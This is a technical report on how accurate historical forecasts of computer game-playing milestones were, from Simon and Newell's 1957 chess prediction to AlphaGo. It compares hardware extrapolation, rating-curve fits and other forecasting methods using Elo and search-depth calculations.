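# How accurate were forecasts of computer game-playing milestones? A comparison of forecasting methods

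## The milestones, the five methods and how errors are measured

Forecasts of computer game playing are predictions of when a program will reach a stated level in a game, such as winning a match against the world chess champion. Researchers have made them since the 1950s, when the first chess and checkers programs appeared, and later forecasters added Go, poker and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. These forecasts are useful for comparing forecasting methods because the games have fixed rules and acknowledged experts, and many of the predictions are in print. Programs have since beaten leading players at all six games, so we can compare the predicted years with the actual ones. This report examines how far apart those years are and whether the gap depends on the forecasting method, the decade or the game.

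The best-known case dates from 14 November 1957, when Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and Allen Newell had written some of the first artificial intelligence programs, and they published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four of the talk's ten-year predictions. The other three were about a new mathematical theorem, music of aesthetic value and the form of psychological theories. A computer beat the world chess champion in May 1997, about thirty years after the deadline.

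Simon did not regard this as a failure. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. Whether he was right depends on what counts as fulfilling a prediction and how one measures a miss.

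### What happened, and when

A milestone is a dated event in which a program first reaches a stated level against humans. The table lists the main ones, along with two cases of solving a game, a harder achievement that forecasters have also tried to date.

| Game | Date | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 18 August 1994 | Chinook takes the man-machine world title from Marion Tinsley | Tinsley resigned the match on health grounds after six draws |
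| Checkers | July 2007 | The Chinook team solves the game: perfect play is a draw | Proof from the standard starting position |
| Chess | May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 | Six games at standard tournament time controls |
| Poker | January 2015 | A University of Alberta team essentially solves heads-up limit hold'em | Two players, fixed bet sizes |
| Go | 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Full board, no handicap, two hours each plus overtime |
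| Poker | January 2017 | Libratus beats four professionals | Two players at a time, no limit on bets, 120,000 hands |
| StarCraft II | December 2018 | AlphaStar beats two professionals, 5–0 each | Private matches on one map, with one of the three playable races |
| Dota 2 | 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the world champion team OG 2–0 | 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes |
| Poker | July 2019 | Pluribus's developers report its wins over professionals | Six players, no limit on bets |
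| StarCraft II | October 2019 | AlphaStar's developers report Grandmaster level | Online ladder games with all three races |

Beating people at a game is a different target from solving it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard three-step scale for solving. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone knows the result of perfect play, weakly solved when there is also a practical strategy that secures that result from the starting position, and strongly solved when there is such a strategy for every legal position. Checkers is weakly solved, because a program can at least draw against any opponent with either colour.

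Poker involves chance and hidden cards, so Bowling and colleagues used a looser standard, based on a flawless opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. If even that opponent's winnings would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that the strategy is imperfect, the game counts as "essentially" weakly solved. The threshold is about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Polaris had already reached the easier target of beating professionals in 2008, when it won what they call the first meaningful match against them. In checkers, thirteen years passed between a program winning the title and the game being solved. A forecast that computers will "conquer" a game could therefore refer to either milestone.

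### One milestone, several dates

Resolution criteria are the conditions that determine whether and when a forecast event has happened. Most old forecasts didn't include any, and the choice of criteria can change the event's date by years.

According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, the chess machine first beat a reigning champion in a single game at regular time controls in February 1996. Kasparov won that match 4–2, so Deep Blue did not reach the match milestone until the following year. Simon and Newell, however, had forecast that a computer would *be* champion. The 1997 match was an exhibition with no title at stake, and computers could not enter official championship events. Read literally, the forecast's escape clause about the rules applied, so the forecast can be neither right nor wrong. In a forum post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Crocker, 1997), Lee Daniel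 Crocker objected that Deep Blue had been built to beat one man and would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds that a human challenger must survive. He thought a computer champion was still a few years off. Nearly everyone else settled on May 1997, which seems sensible because the forecasters plainly meant playing strength rather than formal eligibility.

The checkers milestone is harder to date, because the first win over a champion falls in 1992, 1994 or 1995 depending on the wording. The checkers federations refused to let a computer play for the human title, but Tinsley gave up that title and agreed to play Chinook anyway, so they created a separate man-machine championship. In their 1992 match, Chinook won two games but lost the match, four wins to two with 33 draws. In April 1994 it beat Derek Oldbury, by then the official human champion, by three wins to none in a test match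 whose score both sides kept secret. Tinsley played a rematch that August and unexpectedly resigned after six draws, according to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*. The organisers declared Chinook champion, and doctors diagnosed Tinsley with cancer the following week, so nobody knows whether the 1994 program was better than he was. Chinook first won a title match over the board in January 1995, against Don Lafferty, with one win and 31 draws. The choice of date hardly matters for a forecast made in 1960, but for one made in 1990 it changes the wait from two years to as many as five.

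In Go, when a milestone counts as reached also depends on the board size and the handicap. The site computer-go.info lists two matches between a computer and Fan Hui, a professional based in France. In August 2009 he lost one game of three to the program MoGo on a small 9×9 board. In October 2015 he lost all five official games to AlphaGo on the full 19×19 board. Google DeepMind, in *AlphaGo*, describes the 2015 match as the first ever between an AI system and a Go professional, which is true only if it means matches on the full board without a handicap. The company announced the result on 27 January 2016, so for more than three months people could still forecast an event that had already happened. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol, whom Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called the top player of the past decade, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time,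 3–0.

The result of a match also depends on how well the two sides know each other. In 1995 the Go program HandTalk beat two of three trainee professionals with a 13-stone handicap in its favor. Three years later a middling amateur gave a commercial version 20 stones and won, after playing many games to learn its weaknesses. The commercial version may have been weaker, but the account on computer-go.info emphasizes the amateur's practice more. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan complained in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that Kasparov had prepared poorly and did not understand the machine's weaknesses. A program that wins one short match might do worse after its opponents have studied it for a season.

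The video game matches were also played under restricted rules. OpenAI Five beat OG with a limited set of heroes, so the win does not fulfil a forecast about Dota 2 with every hero available. AlphaStar dropped the most severe of its restrictions between December 2018 and October 2019, but it only reached Grandmaster, the league of about 200 players at the top of a regional ladder, which is a lower standard than winning the world championship.

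### Five ways of arriving at a date

In hardware extrapolation, the forecaster estimates how fast a computer must be to play at champion level, then predicts when a computer that fast will exist. In a rating-curve fit, the forecaster plots the strength of the best programs by year and extends the line or curve until it crosses the champion's level.

Expert judgement is a date or level given by one expert or a small panel without a stated model. Simon and Newell's forecast fits this category because they cited existing programs and the speed of research but didn't show how they got from these to ten years. A practitioner survey asks many people who build or study such systems the same question and pools their answers. The last method, the betting market, covers any arrangement in which forecasters stake money or points, from bookmakers' odds to private wagers. In 1968, for example, the chess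 master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years.

The methods overlap somewhat. An expert may have a hardware trend in mind, and a bettor may simply have read the latest survey. A forecast's classification depends on the procedure that the forecaster made public, because that is the part another person could repeat.

### Elo ratings, plies and dan ranks

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which the international chess federation adopted around 1970. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game is

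expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. With *d* = 0 the formula gives 0.5. With *d* = 200 it gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. After each event a player's rating rises if the actual score beat the expected one, and falls if it was lower.

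Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts a master, in the loose sense, at a rating of 2200, the grandmaster title at 2500 and Kasparov's peak at 2851. Levy was rated 2380. The Elo formula gives Kasparov an expected score of 0.94 against him, so "beats a chess master" is a much easier milestone than "beats the champion". Computers took eight years to get from one to the other, from Deep Thought's 4–0 win over Levy in 1989 to Deep Blue's match against Kasparov in 1997.

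A ply is one move by one player, so a full chess move, with one turn for each side, is two plies. Programmers count search depth in plies because each further ply multiplies the work. With *b* plausible moves in every position, a search *d* plies deep examines roughly *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta search, the standard method for skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move, cuts this to about *b*^(*d*/2) at best. In their half of the 1997 article with Seirawan, Simon and Toshinori Munakata put Deep Blue's effective branching at four or five moves per ply. Its speed had doubled between the two Kasparov matches, which they estimated added only a fraction of a ply. Calculating log 2 / log 4.5 gives a little under half a ply. Chinook's hardware improved far more between 1992 and 1994, with twice as many processors, each five times as fast. It gained at least two plies, on top of an average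 minimum depth of 19.

Go has several ranking scales that use the word "dan", so a forecast of "a 5-dan program" can't be scored unless the scale is specified. Amateurs climb through the kyu grades, which count down to 1, and then through the dan grades, which count up to about 7. One amateur grade corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. Professional dans run from 1 to 9 and are much closer together in strength. Online servers award their own dans, and a server 9-dan may differ greatly in strength from a professional 9-dan. The tables at computer-go.info mix all three scales, writing "6d" for an amateur, "9p" for a professional and "9d on Tygem" for a server rank.

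### Measuring a miss

The simplest measure is the signed error, the forecast year minus the actual year, which is negative when the forecast was too early. For the 1958 paper, the error is 1968 − 1997 = −29 years. This is the most lenient reading, because 1968 is the last year that "within ten years" allows.

The waiting-time ratio divides the actual wait by the forecast wait, both counted from the day of the forecast. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. Simon and Newell forecast a wait of 10 years and the actual wait was 39, so their ratio is 39/10 = 3.9. The choice of dates matters very little for this forecast. Counting from the 1957 talk changes the error from −29 to −30 years and the ratio from 3.9 to 4.0, while accepting the single game of February 1996 as the milestone would change them to −28 years and 3.8.

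Two measures are needed because an error in years doesn't reflect how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than many had predicted, a signed error of about +10. Someone who said in 2015 that Go would fall in 2026 expected to wait 11 years and waited one, so the ratio of actual to expected wait is 0.09. Someone who named the same year in 1996 expected to wait 30 years and waited 20, a ratio of 0.67, which is much closer to the ideal of 1. Forecasts that are too early can have any ratio above 1, while those that are too late fall between 0 and 1. Averaging ratios can therefore mislead. A forecast four times too short (4.0) and another four times too long (0.25) average to more than 2, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts were too early overall. Using medians or logarithms avoids this. The choice of measure can also change which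 forecasting method is most accurate.

Neither measure suits a forecast stated as a probability. The usual measure for those is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The usual obstacle to scoring old predictions this way is that they came without probabilities, so the percentages in the next two examples are invented. If Simon and Newell were 90% sure of their deadline, they score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, because it passed without a computer champion. Seirawan admitted after the 1997 match that he had expected Kasparov to win easily. If he gave Deep Blue a 10% chance, he scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 as well. The scores are equal, even though one forecast was wrong by 29 years and the other concerned a single match,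 because the Brier score measures misplaced confidence and not distance in time.

Some forecasters say that a milestone will never be reached. At a 1984 conference, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote about solving full-scale versions of poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". About eighteen years later, Bowling and colleagues quoted the remark in the article that reported the solution of one such version. Once the event has occurred, an unqualified "never" has an infinite signed error and a waiting-time ratio of zero. Expressed as a probability, it is 0% for every deadline, so it gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, for each deadline by which the event has occurred.

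A single "never", treated as an infinite date, makes the mean infinite, so a common shortcut is to drop these answers and average the rest. This removes only the latest forecasts. Suppose five people were asked in 1980 when a computer would beat the chess champion, and they answered 1985, 1990, 2005, never and never. The mean of the three dates is 1993, about four years too early. The median of all five answers, with "never" ranked after every date, is 2005, eight years too late. The shortcut can also make a group look less optimistic when it has become more so. If the two people who said "never" later changed their answers to 2030 and nobody else moved, the mean would rise from 1993 to 2008, while the median would stay at 2005. The median is the safer summary as long as fewer than half the panel say "never". If more than half do, the median is itself "never", and it is better to report the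 share who gave that answer alongside the dates from the others.

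## Extrapolating from computing speed

Hardware extrapolation predicts the date of a milestone in four steps. The forecaster estimates how fast future machines will be, works out how many plies ahead a machine of that speed can search, converts that depth into a rating, and finds the year when the rating passes the champion's. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, traces the approach to 1978, when the researchers Gillogly and Newborn independently compared the strength of chess programs with the computing power they used.

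The most instructive example is *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), published in the October issue of *Scientific American*. It describes Deep Thought, which its four authors had built as graduate students and which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Three of the four had since joined IBM to design Deep Thought's successor, the future Deep Blue. The article gives enough numbers for a reader to repeat the whole calculation.

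### From speed to a rating

Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second. For the next machine, its team planned to use 1,000 custom chips, each searching at least three million positions per second. They allowed for losing about 70% of this capacity in coordinating the chips, which would leave about a billion positions per second. They expected the machine to play its first game in 1992.

A typical chess position offers about 38 legal moves, so searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces that factor to about six. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the example of a program that has found a move that keeps the game level and then considers one that leaves its queen open to capture. The program must check all its own answers to the capture, in case one of them wins the queen back. If none does, it can reject the move without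 looking at the opponent's other 37 replies, since one good reply is enough to refute it.

In a well-ordered search, levels where the program searches only one reply alternate with levels where it searches every reply. Two plies multiply the work by about 38, so one ply multiplies it by √38, or roughly six, on average. Alpha-beta achieves this only if the program tends to try good moves first, and it saves nothing if the moves are in the worst possible order.

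The number of plies that extra speed buys is therefore

extra plies = log(speed-up) / log(6).

A 1,000-fold speed-up gives log 1000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9 plies. Programmers had noticed in the 1970s that each extra ply added about 200 rating points, so 3.9 plies should add about 770. Dividing a billion by 750,000 gives a slightly larger speed-up of 1,333-fold, which yields 4.0 plies and the 800-point gain in the article. Deep Thought had been performing at about 2600 on the US Chess Federation's scale. Adding 800 points gives the predicted rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. By the Elo formula, a player with that advantage scores 95%.

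The team based only part of its forecast on this calculation. They thought that speed alone would allow "a serious challenge to the world champion", and that a long list of other improvements would then bring victory, "perhaps as soon as 1992". They also predicted the 3400 rating only on the condition that the old relation between speed and strength continued to hold.

If each extra ply requires a 4.5-fold speed-up, the middle of Simon and Munakata's range for Deep Blue, instead of a 6-fold one, the same 1,000-fold speed-up adds 4.6 plies and 920 points. If the factor stays at 6 but a ply is worth only 100 points, the gain is about 390 points, still enough to close Deep Thought's gap of about 300 points to Kasparov. At 200 points per ply, closing that gap takes 1.5 plies, or a 15-fold speed-up. The team was planning a speed-up almost seventy times as large as its own model required, which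 left room for a large error in the value of a ply.

Other specialists drew very different conclusions from similar evidence. Hans Berliner's group, which had built the rival machine Hitech, also published experiments on search depth in 1990. Regan recounts that they concluded deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Kasparov took a middle position. In a private message to the Deep Thought team, he conceded that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He reasoned that the very best players could prepare to exploit its weaknesses.

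### What the machine of 1997 achieved

Deep Blue won its match in 1997, so the forecast has a signed error of −5 years. The waiting-time ratio is 7/2 = 3.5, nearly as bad as Simon and Newell's 3.9. This scoring is harsh, since "perhaps as soon as" describes an early possibility rather than a best guess. The errors in the individual steps are more informative.

Deep Blue's hardware arrived late and was slower than planned. According to IBM's technical paper on the machine, the team received its first chips in September 1995 and a corrected version in January 1996, a month before the first match with Kasparov. The 1997 machine had 480 chips instead of the planned 1,000, and each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second instead of the planned 3 million. Its theoretical peak was about a billion positions per second, but only if every chip was always busy. It typically searched close to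 200 million per second in quiet positions and averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match.

The second step, from speed to depth, was reasonably accurate. The 1990 article predicted that a machine examining a billion positions per second would search 14 or 15 plies deep. A machine five to eight times slower should search about one ply less, or 13 or 14 plies. Deep Blue's full search averaged 12.2 plies in three minutes, and its designers estimated that following forcing lines further had reduced that depth by about two plies.

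It was the third step, from depth to rating, that failed. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought. The model turns this into 3.1 extra plies, 620 points and a rating of about 3220. To get the actual performance rating, one can run the Elo formula backwards:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)).

Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.583, which corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives Kasparov's rating before the match as 2820, so Deep Blue performed at about 2880. The American and international rating scales differ, so the table compares margins over Kasparov, which is safer than comparing the ratings themselves. It takes 2900 as his level on the American scale.

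| Machine | Positions per second | Extra plies over Deep Thought | Predicted margin over Kasparov | Margin implied by the match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for 1992 | 1 billion | 4.0 | +500 | Never built |
| Deep Blue, February 1996 | 50–100 million | 2.3–2.7 | +170 to +250 | −120 |
| Deep Blue, May 1997, usual figure | 200 million | 3.1 | +320 | +58 |
| Deep Blue, May 1997, match average | 126 million | 2.9 | +270 | +58 |

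Six games are a small sample, but a player 320 points stronger would score about 5.2 points on average, and would score 3.5 or fewer less than one time in twenty. The 1996 result is also evidence against a gap that large. Regan rates the play independently of who won, by comparing each move with the choices of a much stronger modern program. By this measure, Deep Blue's 1997 moves rate 2850, give or take 190. Kasparov's rate only 2585, give or take 260, which supports the view that he played below his usual level. The ranges are too wide to determine the gap between the two players, but they don't support a rating of 3220 for Deep Blue.

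The two matches also allow a rough division of the five-year error. If each ply had been worth 200 rating points, the machine of February 1996 would already have been the strong favorite. Late hardware therefore accounts for about four of the five years, and overestimating the value of a ply accounts for the other one. The rating error was large, but it had little effect on the date because the plan included a generous margin.

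In that last year, IBM's engineers more than doubled the number of chips, but they considered the search good enough already and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores a position. The number of features it recognized rose from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, with many added in response to problems in the 1996 games. Under the 1990 model, doubling the speed adds 77 points, while Deep Blue's margin over Kasparov improved by 178. Much of that improvement could be chance, but Schaeffer and Plaat also thought the biggest advances were in evaluation.

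Hsu himself concluded from the 1996 defeat that speed alone had not been enough. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but he then identified its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu compared this with a 1984 match in which David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0, although the two were of similar strength. Kasparov's 1990 objection was correct about the 1996 match but wrong about the 1997 rematch.

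### What an extra ply is worth

The figure of 200 points was reasonable given the evidence available in 1990. The usual experiment was self-play, in which a program plays a copy of itself that searches one ply less. Ken Thompson did this in 1982 with the chess machine Belle, at depths of 3 to 8 plies, and found an average gain of 246 points per ply. A follow-up in 1983 extended the search to 9 plies and found a gain of 217. In 1990 Berliner's group measured 195 for Hitech. None of these experiments showed the gain per ply clearly declining as the search got deeper.

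Thompson's matches had 20 games each and Berliner's had 16, too few to reliably show diminishing returns. If the version that searches deeper wins a 20-game match 15–5, its estimated advantage is 191 rating points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to almost 480. Heinz reanalyzed the published experiments and judged that each match needed at least 1,000 games to reveal diminishing returns.

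Heinz then ran matches of that size with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. In each of seven matches, one version searched one ply deeper than the other, from 6 plies against 5 up to 12 against 11. The versions played each opening twice, switching colors, and a calibration match between identical versions confirmed that the opening book was fair. The first report covered 17,150 games, and Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. Haworth's *Self-Play* gives the complete results.

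| Search depths | Score of the deeper version | Games drawn | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 71.5% | 30.5% | +159 |
| 7 v 6 | 72.5% | 35.5% | +169 |
| 8 v 7 | 68.8% | 40.4% | +137 |
| 9 v 8 | 68.4% | 41.2% | +134 |
| 10 v 9 | 65.9% | 48.4% | +115 |
| 11 v 10 | 62.9% | 50.8% | +92 |
| 12 v 11 | 61.8% | 53.1% | +84 |

The gain halves between 7 and 12 plies. The deeper version loses between 10% and 13% of games throughout, but it wins fewer games and draws more as depth increases. Haworth compared every second match and calculated that the decline is more than 99.9% certain. The gains in some neighboring matches, such as those for the eighth and ninth plies, are too close to distinguish.

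With these values, the 1990 forecast would have been a rating of about 2890, almost exactly Kasparov's level. Deep Blue searched about 12 plies, and its extra speed was worth about three of them, so the starting point is near 9. The tenth, eleventh and twelfth plies add 115 + 92 + 84 = 291 points to Deep Thought's 2600. The agreement is partly luck, because Fritz was a different program and Deep Blue's evaluation had also improved. Still, it suggests that most of the 1990 error in rating came from assuming a constant gain at depths that nobody had tested.

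Research on other games had given some earlier warning. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that an extra ply still won about 80% of the points in chess experiments, while its value clearly shrank in checkers and Othello. In the companion paper *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) argued that the straight line in chess was misleading and reflected peculiarities of the game and its programs. Heinz doubted that their evidence would survive strict statistical testing, but his own experiment supported the conclusion.

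Self-play has another limitation that more games cannot fix. Both versions have the same gaps in their chess knowledge, so the one that searches less deeply can't exploit its opponent's gaps as Levy and Kasparov did. Deeper search may therefore raise a program's rating more against a copy of itself than against a well-prepared human.

### Go before and after 2006

In Go, forecasters lacked the step that links computing speed to playing strength. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, so with alpha-beta pruning each ply multiplies the work by √200, or about 14, and a 1,000-fold speed-up adds only 2.6 plies. Those plies were of little use without a good way to judge the final position. A chess program can begin by counting pieces, but in Go the value of a group of stones depends on whether the opponent can capture it, and finding that out may take a long search of its own.

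Faster processors did little to improve Go programs. According to computer-go.info, the best programs' algorithms scaled badly "if at all", and by 2006 progress had slowed even though processor speeds were still doubling every two years. A forecaster in the 1990s who predicted future hardware perfectly would still have had no way to convert that prediction into a dan rank.

This changed with Monte Carlo tree search. The program estimates the value of a move by playing many quick, partly random games from the resulting position to the end, where the score is easy to count. If the program wins 60 of 100 such games, the move gets a value of 0.6. The program stores its results in a tree of positions and uses them to decide where to look next. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this decision, and a French team was working on a closely related method at the same time.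 In its simplest form, the program chooses the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where *n* is the number of games already tried with the move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 games and move B has won 5 of 10. With *c* = 1, A gets 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B gets 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. B has done worse so far, but ten games say little about it. As the games accumulate, the second term shrinks and the program concentrates on the moves that really win.

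The method needs no hand-written formula for judging unfinished positions, and a faster computer improves it directly by playing more games. In 2003 the program Go++ beat a 5-kyu amateur after receiving a nine-stone handicap. In 2008 the French team's program, MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with the same handicap. From about this time, forecasters could at least try to forecast Go progress from hardware, and they could later extrapolate from the program Zen's improvement as well.

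### Hsu's forecast for Go

In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, the architect of Deep Thought and Deep Blue, forecast that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years using brute-force search, the older technique that had worked in chess.

Hsu first considered how pruning could shrink the search tree. In null-move pruning, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position is still good after the opponent has moved twice in a row, it can stop examining that line. Hsu estimated that alpha-beta and null-move pruning together reduce the branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. For Go this is 200^(1/4) ≈ 3.8, compared with six for a chess program using alpha-beta alone. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then search 12 plies in Go, but without properly evaluating the final positions.

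Evaluating positions took the most computation. Hsu thought a program that stored and reused the results of local fights might evaluate each final position by examining between 1,000 and a million further positions. At the upper end, the machine would have to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He estimated that a modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that using 480 such chips would add another factor of 100, and that ten years of hardware progress would add a third factor of 100. He also had to assume that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players.

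Critics objected immediately. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* argued that deciding which stones are alive is as hard as the original problem, and that local fights affect each other too much for stored results to remain valid. Its author thought Monte Carlo methods were the most promising approach. Hsu compared the Go programmers who belittled brute force to the chess experts of forty years earlier.

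AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, nine years after the article and within the deadline. Taking 2017 as the forecast year gives a signed error of +1 and a waiting-time ratio of 0.9, far better than the 1990 forecast. But AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Its developers reported that it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, whereas Hsu's plan called for up to a million times more.

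Hsu's 2007 forecast was accurate about the date, and anyone who had planned around it would have been better prepared than someone who trusted the many predictions of a longer wait. But it is very weak evidence for hardware extrapolation, because nobody completed the machine it described and the winning program did not depend on its key assumptions. Hsu was right that much greater computing power would be available and that Go was not permanently out of reach, but those two beliefs weren't enough to arrive at 2017. In 1990 his team had chosen the right technique but named too early a date. Because the 2007 forecast reached a good date with the wrong technique, the two forecasts' average error is less informative about the method's accuracy than it seems.

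### Checkers as a computing project

Solving checkers looks like a better case for hardware extrapolation, because the amount of work is easier to estimate and success doesn't depend on how an opponent prepares. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Storing each position's result would take around 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and a proof by search alone would need to visit about 10²¹ positions even under very optimistic assumptions. Neither was practical, so Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta combined stored results with search.

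Checkers researchers built endgame databases by working backwards from the end of the game. A program first determined the result of every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. Positions at each stage could only lead to known results or to repetition. Other programs meanwhile searched forwards from the opening until each important line reached a position in the databases. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces leave the board quickly and the two searches meet fairly early. Adding a piece to the databases shortened the forward search but multiplied the number of positions by about ten.

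Memory and disk space therefore mattered as much as processor speed. The databases for up to ten pieces hold 39 trillion results, which the team compressed into 237 gigabytes that programs could still read quickly. Even so, reading them from disk slowed the forward search. Saving the whole proof would have taken tens of terabytes, so the team kept only the top of it, about ten million positions, and recalculated the rest when needed.

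The team began in 1989 and finished the eight-piece databases in 1996. That raised hopes of a full solution, but the remaining problem was still too hard and the work stopped. The team's later account of that hope did not give a year, so we cannot calculate a signed error, but the hope was premature because the proof came eleven years later. The team started again in 2001 because computers had improved so much, and rebuilt in a month the eight-piece databases that had first taken seven years.

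A forecast made in 1996 would have depended heavily on its assumptions about hardware. The ten-piece databases contain 88 times as many positions as the eight-piece ones. At the average pace of 1989–1996, they would have taken about 620 years, so a forecaster who ignored faster machines would have called the project hopeless. At the pace of 2001, they would have taken a little over seven years, and the team finished them in 2005. A forecaster who expected the improvement in hardware could have put the databases in roughly the right decade. The forward search, which took two more years with about 50 computers, was harder to predict because nobody could know in advance how many positions the proof would need.

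In 2007 the team expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved, given considerably more resources, and chess to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invented new technology. That qualification matters because a count of positions indicates how much computing known methods need, and a better algorithm can reduce that amount at any time.

### Poker and StarCraft

Forecasters can make the same kind of estimate for solving a small, fixed version of poker, such as two-player limit hold'em. They can count the decisions in the game, work out how much memory a complete strategy would need, and estimate when a computer could store and refine it. This method estimates when a known algorithm could solve the game, but not when a program will beat professionals, which Polaris did seven years before the Alberta team essentially solved the game.

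Forecasters also could not apply the chess formula to poker, because looking one bet further ahead does not add a consistent number of rating points. A chess search starts from a position that both players can see, whereas a poker player's best move depends on which cards the opponent may hold and how the opponent interprets earlier bets. A good poker strategy also has to bluff unpredictably.

The chess calculation is even harder to apply to StarCraft II. Players act in real time, control many units at once and see only part of the map, so there is no natural equivalent of a ply. AlphaStar also acquired most of its skill during training, before any match began. A forecaster could have used hardware trends to estimate when a given amount of training would become affordable, but not how much training a program would need to reach professional level. There were no earlier programs whose strength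 rose measurably with computing power, so forecasters had no basis for estimating that amount.

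## Fitting curves to playing strength

A rating-curve fit skips processors, plies and training altogether. The forecaster needs only the best program's rating for each year, plus a decision about which years to use and what kind of curve to draw through them. With a straight line, the calculation is

year of crossing = current year + (champion's rating − program's rating) / yearly gain.

A program that trails the champion by 400 points and gains 50 a year needs eight years to catch up. If it actually gains 40 a year, it needs ten. With a gap of 1,600 points, the same error in the slope adds eight years instead of two, so curve fitting should become more reliable as programs approach the champion.

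The calculation works only if the program and the champion have ratings on the same scale. Chess programs got theirs by entering human tournaments, and Go programs by playing people on servers or taking handicap stones. If programs play only each other, their ratings can rise for years without showing how far they are from the champion's level. The forecaster also assumes that the people and money behind the programs stay roughly constant, and that no new technique changes the pace. Earlier changes of technique don't undermine the forecast if they came often enough to be part of the slope.

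There is some reason to expect playing strength to rise in a straight line over time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, and that steady gains required exponential growth in computing. Processor speeds grew exponentially for decades. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, attributed about half of the progress in chess and Go to hardware, though she called the chess estimates very noisy. Fitting a curve to ratings is therefore partly a hardware extrapolation, but the forecaster estimates the effect of faster machines from past ratings instead of calculating it from search depth.

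### Chess: 1994 and 1998

David Levy, the chess master who had bet against the programs in 1968, made a forecast of this kind in 1986. According to the Usenet discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), he graphed programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the graph, which reached world champion level in 1994. The signed error is −3 years and the waiting-time ratio is 11/8, or 1.4. By 1989, however, Levy's own guess was 2014.

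Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2000 points. Kasparov's rating before the 1997 match was 2820, so programs would have had to gain about 59 points a year to reach it by 1994. Grace's average over four decades is about 50 points a year, which gives 1996. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated a gain of roughly 40 points a year since 1960, which gives the middle of 2000. All three slopes are plausible readings of the same history, but the earliest and latest dates are more than six years apart.

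The rating a computer needed to match the best human also rose. When Levy drew his graph, the highest rating on record was Bobby Fischer's 2785. Kasparov later became the first player to pass 2800, according to Regan, and his record was 66 points higher than Fischer's. At 50 points a year, that difference adds more than a year to the forecast.

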